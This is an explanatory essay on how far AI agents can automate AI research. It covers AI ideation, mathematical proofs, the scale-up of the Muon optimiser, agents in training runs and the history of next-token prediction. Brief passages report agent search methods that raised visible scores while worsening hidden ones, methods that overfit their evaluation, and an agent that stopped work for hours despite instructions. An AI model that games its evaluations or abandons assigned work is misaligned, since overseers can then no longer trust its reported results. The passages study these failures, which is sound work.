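These models are from early 2026, and newer ones do better. According to 机器之心's *Auto-Research「终极大考」* (2026), a Chinese news report from August, scores on the public leaderboard had kept rising, but the best were still far from the benchmark's limit.

### Ideas that look better than they work

AI ideas can also look good as proposals but work badly in practice. In a 2024 study, Chenglei Si and colleagues had experts in natural language processing review research proposals without knowing who had written them. The reviewers rated proposals by an AI system built on Claude 3.5 Sonnet as more novel than those written by other experts. This suggested that AI might already be good at the creative part of research.

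In *The Ideation-Execution Gap* (2025), Si and colleagues then tested whether the ideas worked. They randomly assigned AI and human ideas to 43 researchers, who each spent over 100 hours carrying one out and writing a short paper about it. Other experts reviewed the papers, again without knowing where the ideas came from. Scores fell significantly more for the AI ideas than for the human ideas on every measure, including novelty. The AI ideas lost their lead, and the human ideas scored higher on several measures.

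This is strong evidence because the ideas were randomly assigned to researchers, so the human ideas did not just go to better researchers. The result also casts doubt on any test in which people, or other models, rate proposals that nobody has carried out. A proposal can sound exciting even if carrying it out would reveal a weak comparison or a tiny effect. The study used a model from 2024, so the size of the gap today is unknown.

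The gap matters less if agents can carry out ideas with little of a researcher's time. If a lab's agents can implement fifty ideas overnight, instead of a researcher spending 100 hours on each, the lab doesn't have to choose its ideas as carefully. It can tolerate many bad ones, as long as it has the compute to test them and can trust the results.

### New ideas in mathematics

Mathematical results from late 2026 suggest a very different picture of AI's inventiveness. One example concerns 3-SAT, a basic problem in computer science. It starts with a set of conditions, each with three parts joined by "or", such as "A is true, or B is true, or C is false". The problem is to decide whether any choice of true and false values satisfies all of them. With n variables there are 2^n choices, so trying them all takes exponentially long.

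Better methods existed, but they still took exponential time. In 1999, Russell Impagliazzo and Mohan Paturi introduced the exponential time hypothesis, which holds that this is unavoidable. It states that, for some fixed number c above zero, every algorithm needs time 2^(cn) (*The Exponential Time Refutation*, Computational Complexity, 2026). Researchers used the hypothesis to argue that many other problems must be hard too.

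In October 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic independently disproved the exponential time hypothesis, which implies that no algorithm can solve the logic problem 3-SAT in subexponential time. Anthropic's *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) presents an algorithm whose running time has an exponent that grows more slowly than n, the number of variables. An internal Claude model found the core of the algorithm on October 16 without human input, after writing 14 million tokens. Anthropic's researchers helped it improve the presentation, and the result has a proof in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step. The paper cites work on tensor networks and on octonions, an eight-dimensional number system, which suggests that the proof connects distant subjects. Within days, two researchers had posted simpler proofs.

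Another example shows more clearly which part of the idea was new. The problem is to find the fewest colours needed to colour every point of a flat plane so that no two points exactly one unit apart have the same colour. Seven are enough, and in 2018 Aubrey de Grey used a network of 1,581 points to prove that four are not. When OpenAI announced that five are not enough, Gasarch expected the proof to come from a clever search for a larger network (*Conjectures that I thought would not be proved in my lifetime....were*, 2026).

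OpenAI's model instead proved that if any five-colouring of the plane exists, then a better-behaved kind of five-colouring must exist too, and then showed that the better-behaved kind is impossible. Mathematicians had studied similar colourings for decades, but using them to rule out every five-colouring was new. Gasarch's view is that searching had reached its limits and OpenAI found the new approach the problem needed.

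On TasteVal's scale, this proof would count as at least "modified" and probably "invented", depending on what counts as a component. It is certainly a deep improvement by Cunningham and Shetty's standards. Even if the model only combined known ideas, people do that too. Gasarch's *AI, Math, the document-drop. Non-Tech Thoughts* (2026) makes this point by jokingly contrasting AI, which merely combines known ideas, with most mathematicians, who supposedly come up with new ones.

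### Does cheap checking explain the difference?

AI can have ideas like these in mathematics, yet agents invented little in machine learning. A common explanation is that checking a proof takes much less compute than testing a machine-learning idea. A bad proof wastes only the tokens used to write it, but testing a training method requires training a model.

Anthropic's account of a result connected with the Riemann hypothesis, a famous statement about the pattern of prime numbers, shows how much a model can benefit when failed attempts take few resources. An employee who was not a mathematician told Claude to "take a real stab" at the hypothesis. Claude tried 650 ideas, and none worked. When the employee asked it to try again, it spent a day and a half directing about 60 helper agents, which ran thousands of numerical checks, and found a new lower bound.

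In machine learning, that many attempts would take a lot of computing but would be possible. Running one new method for each problem in MLS-Bench takes about 705 GPU-hours, or five per problem. At that rate, 650 ideas would need about 3,300 GPU-hours, only slightly more than each agent had in InnovationEval. But luck affects the results of such small tests, and a method that wins at this size may fail in a much larger model. Lyu and colleagues call this challenge "scalable discovery under unscalable verification". A correct proof, by contrast, needs no further testing. The subexponential algorithm is subexponential for any number of variables, however few examples anyone has tried.

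There is only weak evidence so far that agents are inventive in the parts of machine learning where tests are fast, as we would expect them to be if easy checking were enough. Lyu and colleagues let Gemini 3.1 Pro make many more attempts at some of their quicker problems. Its best scores rose at first and then levelled off, and on a harder deep-learning problem they stayed below the best human method. Two other search methods improved or maintained the scores the agent could see but worsened the hidden ones.

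Work on chip code suggests the same. A program can check this code in seconds, and AI has improved it. In 2025, Google's AlphaEvolve sped up an important piece of Gemini's training code by 23%. An AI system called TTT-Discover later beat the best human versions of another piece of code by more than 15%. But the engineers who had set that task called its strategy "similar to the current best humans, but executed better", crediting its execution more than its originality. *Q: How much has discovery accelerated?* (2026), a METR note from August, found that public discoveries had sped up somewhat in mathematics but not dramatically in optimisation problems, although both are often easy to check. AI companies may have made discoveries they did not publish.

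Easy checking therefore seems to be only part of the explanation. A model may also be able to learn more by thinking in mathematics than in machine learning. In mathematics, it can often work out exactly why an attempt failed and use that to improve the next one. The success of a training method depends on how large networks behave, which nobody can yet derive from first principles. This difference would also explain why Wen and colleagues' model forecast results well after training on past outcomes, but not after training to reason first.

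The comparison between the two fields is also not quite fair. An unreleased research model found the 3-SAT algorithm, whereas InnovationEval and MLS-Bench tested public models, some of them months older. Newer models may already contribute more than these tests suggest, as Codex reportedly did in its work on GPT-6.2 Astra. The companies also publish their mathematical successes without saying how many problems their models failed to solve, while benchmarks count every failure.

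A lab could separate these explanations by giving one model three kinds of problem: open questions in mathematics, machine-learning problems with quick and reliable tests, and machine-learning problems that take long training runs to test. If the difficulty of checking ideas is the main obstacle, the model should come up with new ideas for the first two kinds and struggle with the third. If it struggles with both kinds of machine-learning problem, making ideas easier to check won't be enough.

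Cunningham and Shetty expect pretraining to be particularly hard for agents because it is expensive to tell whether a change will work at scale.

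## Can AI carry an idea from a small test to a frontier-scale training run?

A frontier training run takes so much compute that a lab can't do a full run for every method it wants to compare. Instead, it tests methods on small models, predicts which will still help in a large one, and fixes whatever breaks as the models grow. An AI system that had excellent ideas but couldn't do this work would still need people to turn those ideas into better models.

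### Why small results mislead

A method's advantage can shrink or even reverse as the model grows. For example, a filter that removes repetitive web pages can help a small model, which needs so little text that enough remains after strict filtering. A large model needs far more text, and if the filter removes most of what is available, the model has to train on the rest many times and learns less from each pass.

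The best settings also change with model size. In *Muon is Scalable for LLM Training*, Liu, Su and colleagues (2025) used a learning rate of 0.00095 for a model with 399 million parameters and 0.00083 for one with 1.5 billion, which also processed 2.7 times as many examples per step. A good method may therefore fail in a large model only because the lab kept the settings from its small tests.

Badly chosen settings can also make a method look better than it is. In *Tune the Baseline First*, Xin (2026) tested a new version of weight decay, a technique that shrinks a model's parameters slightly at every training step to stop them growing too large. With the same settings for both versions, the new one was 1.52 times as compute-efficient as the old one. After Xin tuned each version separately, the figure fell to 1.03. But the remaining advantage was real and grew with model size, so dismissing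 the method over such a small gain might also have been a mistake. Xin's largest model had only 15 million active parameters, so nobody knows how far the growth continues.

Some problems don't appear in small tests. In a large model or a long run, internal values can grow until the chips no longer represent them accurately. The prediction error may then jump (a loss spike) or climb and never come back down (divergence). The method's code may also need rewriting to run on thousands of chips that each hold only part of the model.

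### The usual steps

A lab starts with many small runs and keeps the methods that beat its current recipe. It then trains increasingly large models with each surviving method and fits a scaling law, a formula that predicts a model's error from its size, data and compute. Researchers choose the learning rate and other settings either by extrapolating from the small models or by adjusting the method so that the same settings work at every size. The lab then runs a large trial, still much smaller than the final run but big enough to expose new faults. During the full run, engineers watch the measurements and regularly save checkpoints they can return to if something goes wrong.

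A hypothetical example shows why the lab needs tests of several sizes. Suppose the present recipe has an error of 3.0 × C^(−0.050) and a new method has an error of 2.9 × C^(−0.045), where C is compute in multiples of the smallest test. The new method starts with a lower error, but its error falls more slowly as compute increases.

| Compute | Present recipe | New method | New method's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
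| 1 | 3.000 | 2.900 | 0.100 |
| 10 | 2.674 | 2.615 | 0.059 |
| 100 | 2.383 | 2.357 | 0.026 |
| 1,000 | 2.124 | 2.125 | −0.001 |
| 10,000 | 1.893 | 1.916 | −0.023 |

In the smallest test, the present recipe would need about twice as much compute as the new method to match its performance. In a full run at 10,000, the present recipe would need 22% less. The two would tie in a single trial at a tenth of full size, so the lab could foresee the new method's loss only from the trend across tests of different sizes.

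Noise makes the trend harder to see. If the errors of identical runs have a standard deviation of 0.01, the measured lead at 100 could easily be 0.012 or 0.040 instead of 0.026. With one run of each method, a researcher couldn't tell whether the lead was disappearing or levelling off.

### Muon starts in a speed contest

The optimiser Muon, which updates a model's parameters during training, went through these steps largely in public. Most of the parameters are in matrices (tables of numbers), and at each training step the optimiser adds a matrix of small changes to each one. With the standard optimiser, AdamW, a few strong patterns tend to dominate these changes. Muon gives all the patterns about the same strength, so the model also learns from the weaker ones.

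In mathematical terms, Muon starts from M, a running average of recent changes, which factors into UΣVᵀ. The diagonal of Σ holds the strengths of the patterns, and Muon replaces M with approximately UVᵀ, in which every strength is 1. Finding the exact factors would take too long. Muon instead scales M so that each strength s lies between 0 and 1, then applies this formula five times:

s → 3.4445s − 4.7750s³ + 2.0315s⁵

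This brings most strengths fairly close to 1 using only matrix multiplications, which chips do quickly. Liu and colleagues also tried ten rounds, which gave a more accurate result but not a better model.

Keller Jordan and collaborators developed the Muon optimizer in 2024 for the NanoGPT speedrun. It cut the record from 31.4 to 24.9 minutes on eight chips, according to *modded-nanogpt*, the contest's code repository. Jordan's *Muon optimizer* reports that it learned over 30% more efficiently from the same data and added less than 3% to the running time of each step. The contest made it less likely that the AdamW baseline was badly tuned, because anyone who could tune it to match Muon could have won the record back.

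But the model had only 124 million parameters, and a record run used about 3.3 GPU-hours. Nobody yet knew whether Muon would help a model with billions of parameters or run efficiently on a large cluster.

### Moonshot's changes to Muon

Moonshot AI, the Chinese company that makes the Kimi models, took up both questions in a February 2025 paper by Liu and colleagues. Muon's advantage faded as the models got larger and trained on more text. The values of the parameters and layer outputs kept growing, beyond the range in which the chips' compact number format is accurate, so the team added weight decay, which AdamW already had and the original Muon lacked.

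They checked this on a model with 800 million parameters and 100 billion tokens of text, about five times the usual amount for a model that size. Muon learned faster at first without weight decay, but Muon with weight decay ended with a lower error than plain Muon or AdamW. In the speedrun's much shorter runs, ordinary weight decay had hurt results overall, so a researcher who relied on the contest alone would have left out weight decay, which large models needed.

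The team also had to correct the size of Muon's changes, which depended on the shape of the matrix. For a matrix with A rows and B columns, the typical change is 1/√max(A, B), so it is half as large when the longer side is 8,192 as when it is 2,048. In large models, some matrices changed too little to learn well, while others changed so much that training became unstable. The team multiplied each change by 0.2 × √max(A, B), which makes the typical change 0.2 for every matrix, similar to AdamW's. Muon could then use the learning rate and weight decay that a lab had already tuned for AdamW.

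Running Muon on many chips required another change. AdamW updates each parameter separately, so each chip can handle its own share. Muon needs the whole matrix at once, so Moonshot wrote a version in which chips gather the missing pieces, calculate the full update and discard the parts they don't need. This version requires up to 25% more communication between chips than AdamW, but it stores half as much extra data for each parameter.

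After making these changes, the team trained models of five sizes, from 399 million to 1.5 billion parameters, and fitted a curve relating error to compute for each optimiser. Muon needed about 52% of AdamW's compute to reach the same error. The comparison was fair to AdamW because the team had searched for AdamW's best settings and reused them for Muon.

The curves also suggest that Muon's saving shrinks as training compute grows. The error is 2.506 × C^(−0.052) for Muon and 2.608 × C^(−0.054) for AdamW, where C is compute in petaflop/s-days (one is a million billion operations per second for a day). If the curves held up to the compute of Moonshot's later model Kimi K2, Muon would need about 69% of AdamW's compute to reach the same error. That prediction is very rough, because rounding in the published exponents alone allows anything from 57% to 85%, and Kimi K2 has a different design from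 the five test models.

Moonshot also compared Muon directly with AdamW on a larger model, the 16-billion-parameter Moonlight. After training on 1.2 trillion tokens, the Muon version scored 37.2 on a coding test and 19.8 on a mathematics test, while an otherwise identical AdamW version scored 29.3 and 16.1. The Muon version did slightly worse on a reasoning test. Moonshot then finished training Moonlight with Muon, on 5.7 trillion tokens in total.

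### A new fault before Kimi K2

Even after that, Muon was not ready for a model with a trillion parameters. *Kimi K2* (2025), Moonshot's report on its next model, describes a trial run of a model with 53 billion parameters, 9 billion of them active for any one token. This time the fault was in attention, where the model computes scores for pairs of tokens that determine how strongly one influences the other. The highest scores quickly passed 1,000, a level that usually causes loss spikes and sometimes divergence.

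The known remedies weren't good enough. One caps the scores after the model calculates them, but the values used to calculate them can keep growing. Another rescales those values first, but doesn't work with the memory-saving form of attention that Kimi K2 uses.

Moonshot's solution, QK-Clip, checks the highest score in each attention head (one of many units that score tokens in parallel). If the highest score S is above 100, QK-Clip shrinks the two sets of parameters that produce it, in the simplest case by multiplying each set by √(100/S). With a highest score of 400, it halves both sets, and the score falls to 100. Only a few heads had the problem, so QK-Clip doesn't change the others.

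Moonshot first checked that clipping didn't make a model learn worse, then used it to train Kimi K2 on 15.5 trillion tokens without a loss spike. The highest attention scores rose to the cap of 100 early in training and fell to a normal range after about 30% of the steps, without anyone adjusting the cap.

Kimi K2's full training run took about 3 × 10²⁴ operations, by the usual estimate of six operations per active parameter per token. If each chip did 400 trillion operations a second, that comes to about two million GPU-hours, some 600,000 times as much as the record in the speedrun contest where Muon began. Muon went from the contest to the full run in only nine months, from October 2024 to July 2025.

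Other Chinese developers then adopted Muon. PyTorch, the project behind a widely used training library, lists GLM-4.5 and the 744-billion-parameter GLM-5 among the models pretrained with Muon. *MeqMuon* (2026) reports that DeepSeek-V4 also used it, with the typical change set at 0.18 instead of 0.2.

Moonshot's changes seem less inventive than Muon itself. Weight decay was an old technique, the correction for matrix shape followed from a short calculation, and QK-Clip is a simple rule. On TasteVal's scale, most of these changes would probably count as "composed" or "modified", which recent agents can already manage. The work was difficult because each fault appeared only after Moonshot had paid for a larger run, and somebody then had to work out the cause.

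Scaling up also involves choices that depend on more than the model's error. For Kimi K2, Moonshot found that doubling the number of attention heads reduced the error by 0.5% to 1.2%. But with long texts, it would have increased the compute needed to serve the model by 83%, so Moonshot kept the smaller number. An agent that only tried to lower the error would have chosen the larger number.

### Failures during the full run

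Hardware failures are so rare on any one chip that small tests rarely reveal them. When Meta trained its OPT-175B model on 992 chips over about two months in 2021 and early 2022, hardware failures forced its engineers to restart the run by hand at least 35 times and replace more than 100 machines. When the prediction error diverged, the engineers lowered the learning rate and went back to an earlier checkpoint. They also tried another optimiser, but progress stalled and they switched back. Meta published the engineers' logbook, which is unusually frank for a record of a large run.

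By 2024, Meta's software was handling most interruptions to training. Meta reported 466 interruptions in 54 days of training its largest Llama 3 model on up to 16,384 chips, and only three needed significant manual work. Of the 466, 419 were unexpected, or about one every three hours. At that rate, a researcher using a single chip would see one about every six years. Meta attributed roughly 78% of the unexpected interruptions to confirmed or suspected hardware faults.

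Meta had therefore automated most routine recovery before capable AI agents existed. People still had to handle faults the software didn't recognise, and problems in the training itself, where restarting a broken machine doesn't help.

### What agents can do in training runs

AI agents now handle some of those unfamiliar faults too. Claude found the cause of the crashes in Anthropic's training jobs, and OpenAI's agents complete most run-monitoring tasks unaided. OpenAI also reports that researchers post fewer requests for help in one of its main technical support channels, and it doesn't think the requests have moved to another channel staffed by people.

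Agents are also very good at making training code run faster. Anthropic tests each new Claude model by giving it code that trains a small model and asking it to speed up the code while still passing the same correctness checks. In May 2025, Claude Opus 4 made the code about 3 times as fast on average. By April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast. A skilled person would need four to eight hours to make it 4 times as fast.

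The progress between models is impressive, but Anthropic cautions that the 52-fold speedup depends heavily on how much room for improvement the starting code leaves. A frontier lab's production code probably leaves much less, because engineers have already worked on it for years. The result therefore doesn't mean that Anthropic can train its own models 52 times as fast.

Agents do worse at deciding whether one training method is really better than another. Prime Intellect's *Autonomous AI research for nanogpt speedrun* (2026) describes a two-week attempt at a version of the contest in which participants may change only the optimiser and related settings. Claude Opus 4.7 reached the target error in 2,930 steps, compared with 2,990 for the best human entry. The two agents in the experiment used about 10,000 runs and 14,000 GPU-hours, and people stepped in about a hundred times.

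The agents made mistakes that matter even more when scaling up. When they tested a new optimiser, they didn't always retune the learning rate first, so they may have rejected good methods because of bad settings. Codex, running GPT-5.5, sometimes stopped runs before the learning rate had finished decaying, even though the error often falls quickly during the decay. Both agents kept adding components and rarely checked whether the old ones still helped. When Prime Intellect had Claude remove components and retune some settings, its record improved by about 20 steps.

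Claude Code also stopped working for about 22 hours in its first session, despite instructions to continue without asking. An agent that did this while monitoring a frontier run could leave thousands of chips idle. Both models now have successors, and Prime Intellect calls its experiment a lower bound on what agents can do, so these weaknesses may already be smaller.

### Anthropic's weak-to-strong study

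The best-known case of AI research that worked on small models and failed on a large one is Anthropic's study from April 2026, in which agents looked for ways to have a weaker model supervise a stronger one. Researchers study this problem, called weak-to-strong supervision, partly because people may one day have to supervise AI systems more capable than themselves. The results, 97% for the agents and 23% for two researchers, measure how much of the performance gap the stronger model (the student) recovered:

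gap recovered = (student's score − teacher's score) / (student's best possible score − teacher's score)

The best possible score is the score the student gets when it trains on correct answers. If the teacher scores 60 and the best possible score is 80, a student that scores 64.6 has recovered 23% of the gap, and one that scores 79.4 has recovered 97%.

The teacher model had 0.5 billion parameters and the student model had 4 billion. Two of Anthropic's researchers spent seven days improving four existing methods. Nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 then worked for five more days, sharing their findings in a forum. The copies' combined 800 hours of work cost about $18,000. The comparison between people and AI wasn't quite even, because the copies started from the researchers' result and had many more hours.

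The gains were much less reliable elsewhere. On data the agents had not used, their best method recovered 94% of the gap in mathematics but only 47% in coding, according to NeuronFeed, a news site. Anthropic found no statistically significant improvement when it tried the method on Claude Sonnet, one of its production models, gentic.news reports.

This shows how misleading a score on small models can be, but it is weaker evidence that agents can't scale up a method. The agents improved the score on small models, as Anthropic had asked. Anthropic hadn't given them a series of larger models or asked them to find out why the method stopped working. It concludes that the main bottleneck in AI safety research is shifting from having and testing ideas to designing evaluations that agents can improve on without overfitting. To be useful for scale-up, such an evaluation would have to predict how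 well a method works at full size.

A later study had better results with a larger model. In August 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude had trained models to score better on public tests for failings such as deception and flattery, without making them less capable. The best method for reducing deception also worked on a model 4.5 times as large. This is encouraging, but post-training an existing model to behave better avoids most of the problems of a long pretraining run.

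### Few full-size runs, but many smaller ones

A lab may run thousands of small experiments for each frontier run, so agents have very few full-size results to learn from. Mistakes in frontier runs also waste far more compute. In the invented example, a lab that chose the new method would waste 22% of its compute. On a run the size of Kimi K2's, that would be about 450,000 GPU-hours, 150 times what each agent had for InnovationEval. A lab can let an agent make far fewer bad guesses at this size than the hundreds it can allow in the speedrun.

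Much of the necessary knowledge is also unpublished. Moonshot described its faults and fixes in unusual detail, but leading labs generally keep their training recipes secret, and even open reports leave out most of the fixes that failed. This is less of an obstacle for an agent working inside a lab, because the agent could read years of code, logs and messages about earlier runs.

On the other hand, training runs give much clearer feedback than problem selection does. Engineers can track the prediction error, the size of the parameters and the attention scores while the model trains. Moonshot could see that attention scores above 1,000 were a problem without consulting a panel of experts. Once an engineer has identified such a fault, much of the remaining work is writing and testing code, which agents already do well.

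Agents can also practise scaling up ideas without a frontier run. A lab could ask an agent to predict from the smallest models which method will win at ten times their compute, run the larger test, and score the prediction. It could repeat this many times at small sizes, then less often at larger ones. Prime Intellect similarly asks whether contests at a series of compute budgets could lead up to training a trillion-parameter model. But such practice can't include faults that first appear at frontier scale.

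The engineering work of scaling up is therefore likely to be automated well before the decision to use a new method in a frontier run. OpenAI says people still decide whether to scale, pause or deploy its systems. People may keep making these decisions even after agents become better at them, because a few hours of human review cost little compared with a failed run. That review would hardly slow research if agents had already run the tests and prepared the evidence.

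## How was next-token prediction at scale found and adopted?

The most consequential decision to scale up an AI method was the bet on next-token prediction, which is used to train today's language models. Its history has six steps: the idea, a small demonstration, evidence that it improves with scale, the decision to pay for a very large run, the engineering of that run, and adoption by rivals. If one of these steps was much rarer than the others, that is a clue to which research task AI will take over last.

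### What the model predicts

Take the sentence "Maria left her umbrella on the train, so when it rained she got wet." A model in training sees everything before the last word and gives each word it knows a probability of coming next. If it gives "wet" a probability of 50%, its error on that word is −ln 0.5, or 0.69. If it gives "wet" only 5%, the error is 3.00. The loss is the average of these errors over all T tokens of a text:

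L = −(1/T) × Σ ln P(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁)

Here xₜ is the token at position t, and P is the probability the model gave it after seeing the tokens before it. Nobody has to label the text, because it already contains the right answers.

The example also shows why such a simple task might teach a model a lot. Hundreds of different words could follow "she got" if those were the only words given. To expect "wet", a reader has to remember the umbrella, notice the rain and know what umbrellas are for.

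### Shannon's guessing game and Bengio's network

Next-token prediction was studied before any computer could make much use of it. In *Prediction and Entropy of Printed English* (1951), Claude Shannon had a person guess an unfamiliar text one letter at a time and revealed the right letter after each mistake. In one passage of 129 letters and spaces, 69% of the guesses were right. With no preceding text, the best possible first guess is right 18% of the time. The guesser was right 60% of the time with 14 letters of context and 80% with about 100. Shannon, who worked at Bell Labs, was studying how far a message could be compressed, and estimated that a letter of English carries only about one bit of information.

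For decades afterwards, engineers mostly predicted words by counting how often each word followed the previous two. *A Neural Probabilistic Language Model* (Bengio, Ducharme and colleagues, 2003) used a neural network instead. The network represented each word as a list of 30 to 100 numbers and learned those numbers while learning to predict, so words with similar uses ended up with similar numbers. A network trained on "The cat is walking in the bedroom" could then give a sensible probability to the unseen sentence "A dog was running in a room".

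The network predicted text better than the best counting methods on two collections of text. Bengio and colleagues expected such models to help with speech recognition, translation and information retrieval. Others had used neural networks for language by 1991, so they did not present the basic idea as new. They contributed partly by scaling it up, using millions of parameters and spreading the training over many processors. Seventeen years later, OpenAI trained GPT-3 with essentially the same objective.

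### Small demonstrations at Google and OpenAI

Researchers next discovered that a model trained to predict text learns things that are useful for other tasks. *Semi-supervised Sequence Learning* (Dai and Le, 2015), from Google, used a recurrent network, an older design that reads text one word at a time. The network learned first from unlabelled text, then from labelled examples of a task, such as deciding whether a film review was positive.

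For the first stage, Dai and Le compared next-word prediction with an autoencoder, which reads a whole passage and then tries to reproduce it. On a set of film reviews, the network's error rate was 13.5% without the first stage and 7.2% with the autoencoder. With next-word prediction, it was 7.6% according to the results table and 9.0% according to the text. Dai and Le suggested that next-word prediction was "a short-term objective" that taught the network only about the next few words. It narrowly beat the autoencoder at sorting newsgroup posts, but they used the autoencoder for what now looks like their most important experiment, in which adding 7.9 million unlabelled Amazon reviews to the first stage cut the error rate on another set of film reviews from 20.3% to 16.7%.

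Some researchers took this up. *Adversarial Training Methods for Semi-Supervised Text Classification* (2016) found next-word pretraining very effective on every dataset it tested. But most researchers did not, and a later revision of *Unsupervised Pretraining for Sequence to Sequence Learning* (2016), another Google paper, called studies like Dai and Le's rare.

OpenAI had one of the few groups that pursued the method. Radford, Jozefowicz and Sutskever (2017), in *Learning to Generate Reviews and Discovering Sentiment*, trained a recurrent network to predict the next character in 82 million Amazon reviews. They weren't sure that such a low-level task would teach the network anything high-level, but one of its 4,096 units tracked whether a review was positive or negative. That unit's value alone was enough to classify film reviews with 92.3% accuracy, compared with 92.9% for all the units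 together. When the researchers held the unit at a positive or negative value, the network generated reviews with the matching sentiment.

On a large set of reviews of restaurants and other businesses, however, the model's accuracy rose by only a little over one percentage point as the number of labelled examples grew ten-thousandfold, and a simple word-counting method did slightly better. Radford and colleagues called this a "capacity ceiling". They proposed larger models, better designs and more varied text, and saw no need to change the training objective.

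In June 2018, OpenAI tried all three in the model now known as GPT-1. In *Improving Language Understanding by Generative Pre-Training*, Radford, Narasimhan and colleagues replaced the recurrent network with a transformer, a Google design that handles long passages better. They also trained the model on over 7,000 books instead of the reviews. After some further training on each task, GPT-1 beat the previous best results on 9 of 12 tasks. It raised the best score on a test of choosing the right ending for a story from 77.6% to 86.5%.

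OpenAI also noticed that the model could do some tasks without further training. To classify a film review, the researchers added the word "very" to the end and checked whether the model gave "positive" or "negative" a higher probability of coming next. This method was right about 80% of the time. Training GPT-1 had taken a month on eight chips, and OpenAI expected more compute and data to bring large gains. But its researchers wrote that nobody yet knew which pretraining objective worked best.

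### BERT and games looked better

Four months later, Google seemed to have settled that question with BERT, which is trained to predict hidden words from the words on both sides. To fill the gap in "She got ___ because she had no umbrella", BERT can use the rest of the sentence, while a next-token model can use only "She got".

BERT scored 80.5 on GLUE, a collection of language tests on which GPT-1 had scored 72.8. Size doesn't explain the whole gap, because a BERT of about GPT-1's size also beat GPT-1. Google began using BERT in its search engine in 2019. That October, its researchers published T5, a model with 11 billion parameters, after many comparisons in which filling in blanks again did better than next-token prediction. These tests mostly involved fine-tuning models on labelled examples, and the scores depended little on writing, which next-token models do naturally and BERT does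 badly.

Reinforcement learning in games also looked promising. DeepMind's AlphaGo had beaten one of the world's best Go players in 2016, and an OpenAI system beat the world champions at the video game Dota 2 in April 2019. OpenAI reported that training the Dota system took about 770 petaflop/s-days of compute, some 800 times the 0.96 used for its first GPT model, GPT-1.

### Evidence that bigger models do better

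For OpenAI's next language model, Radford, Wu and colleagues (2019), in *Language Models are Unsupervised Multitask Learners*, trained models of four sizes on 8 million web pages. They tested the models on tasks without any further training, rather than trying to beat BERT on the tests it had been used for. The smallest model was the size of GPT-1, with 117 million parameters, and the largest, GPT-2, had 1.5 billion. The researchers suspected that a large enough model would learn to do tasks from examples on web pages of people doing them. For instance, a page that gives a French phrase and then its meaning shows how to translate that phrase.

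The results improved steadily with model size. When asked to supply the last word of a passage, the four models, from smallest to largest, were right 46%, 55%, 60% and 63% of the time. GPT-2 could also translate some French, though the team had removed non-English pages from the training data and only about 10 megabytes of French remained.

In absolute terms, GPT-2 was still poor at most tasks. It answered 4.1% of a set of factual questions correctly, and its summaries of news articles barely beat three sentences picked at random. Radford and colleagues called its performance without further training "far from use-able" in practice. They also said it was unclear whether more data and a larger model could make up for the disadvantage of reading in only one direction, which BERT had exposed. But the trend impressed them. Even the largest model had not yet learned all it could from its training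 text, so a bigger one would probably do better.

OpenAI then measured how much better. Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, trained many models with up to 1.5 billion parameters on up to 23 billion tokens and found that loss fell along a smooth curve as model size, data or compute increased. The details of the design mattered surprisingly little. For a given number of parameters, a short, wide network did almost as well as a tall, narrow one. If a lab chooses the best model size for its budget, their formula for the loss is:

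L(C) = (3.1 × 10⁸ / C)^0.050

C is compute in petaflop/s-days. Each tenfold increase in C multiplies the loss by 10^−0.050, or 0.89. The predicted loss is 2.66 with one petaflop/s-day, roughly GPT-1's compute, and 1.76 with 3,650, about what GPT-3 would need. Between those two points, the probability that a typical prediction assigns to the right token rises from 7% to 17%.

Kaplan and colleagues expected larger models to keep improving, but they did not know how far. The formula had to fail eventually, because no model can predict text perfectly. They estimated that it would fail at or before about 10,000 petaflop/s-days, give or take a factor of ten. GPT-3's training run was well inside the range in which the formula might have stopped working. They also could not use a formula for loss to predict which abilities a lower loss would bring, and they listed this among the questions to investigate.

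Joel Hestness and colleagues at the Chinese company Baidu had already published similar curves for several kinds of neural network in 2017, and Kaplan and colleagues named that work among the closest to their own.

### Paying for GPT-3 and building it

OpenAI began raising money for very large training runs before it had the scaling laws. In March 2019, it set up a company that could take outside investment, explaining that it would have to spend billions of dollars on computing and staff. Microsoft invested $1 billion that July. The funding let OpenAI afford an expensive run when one looked worthwhile, but didn't commit it to language models, since it was also working on games and robots.

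OpenAI chose to train GPT-3, which it described in May 2020. The model had 175 billion parameters, over a hundred times as many as GPT-2, and was trained on 300 billion tokens. By an outside estimate at the time, that much cloud computing would have cost about $4.6 million. The researchers found too late that a bug had left some test material in the training text, and decided that retraining the model would cost too much.

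The engineering was demanding, but it built on known methods. At two bytes each, GPT-3's parameters alone take up 350 gigabytes, while the chips OpenAI used held at most 32, so the engineers had to split the model across many chips and keep them all busy. Nvidia had already done this for a next-token model of 8.3 billion parameters in 2019, and Microsoft for one of 17 billion in February 2020. Some of the necessary changes to the network were small. For GPT-2, OpenAI had moved one operation within each layer and given some parameters smaller starting values in networks with more layers.

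GPT-3's loss stayed close to the predicted curve. It scored 76% on the last-word test, where GPT-2 had scored 63%. More surprisingly, it could often pick up a new task from a few examples in its input, without any change to its parameters. Given 64 solved examples, it correctly answered 29.9% of questions from the set on which GPT-2, given none, had answered 4.1%. Its developers still warned that the approach might eventually reach the limits of next-token prediction, or might already be reaching them.

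### Doubts in 2020

Many experts thought GPT-3 was a dead end, or at least less important than it seemed. In July 2020, the linguists Emily Bender and Alexander Koller argued that a system trained only on the form of language, without a link to the world, cannot learn meaning. In August, Gary Marcus and Ernest Davis, two long-standing critics of deep learning, published a list of absurd answers GPT-3 had given to questions about everyday situations. Yann LeCun, then Facebook's chief AI scientist, wrote in October that hoping to reach intelligence by enlarging language models was like trying to reach the moon by building higher-flying planes. Even OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said in July that people were far too excited about GPT-3 because it still made very silly mistakes.

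These critics doubted that better text prediction would lead to understanding or useful work, though few denied that a bigger model would predict text better. In 2020 there was little evidence to prove them wrong. The scaling laws could not settle the argument because they predicted only the loss.

### Rivals build their own

Companies with enough chips started copying GPT-3. DeepMind trained a larger model, Gopher, in November and December 2020, about six months after OpenAI described GPT-3, but published nothing about it for another year. Publication dates therefore make DeepMind look slower than it was.

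The table shows some of the models that followed. All figures except PaLM's come from *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues, 2022).

| Published | Developer | Model | Parameters | Training tokens | Tokens per parameter |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| May 2020 | OpenAI | GPT-3 | 175 billion | 300 billion | 1.7 |
| August 2021 | AI21 Labs | Jurassic-1 | 178 billion | 300 billion | 1.7 |
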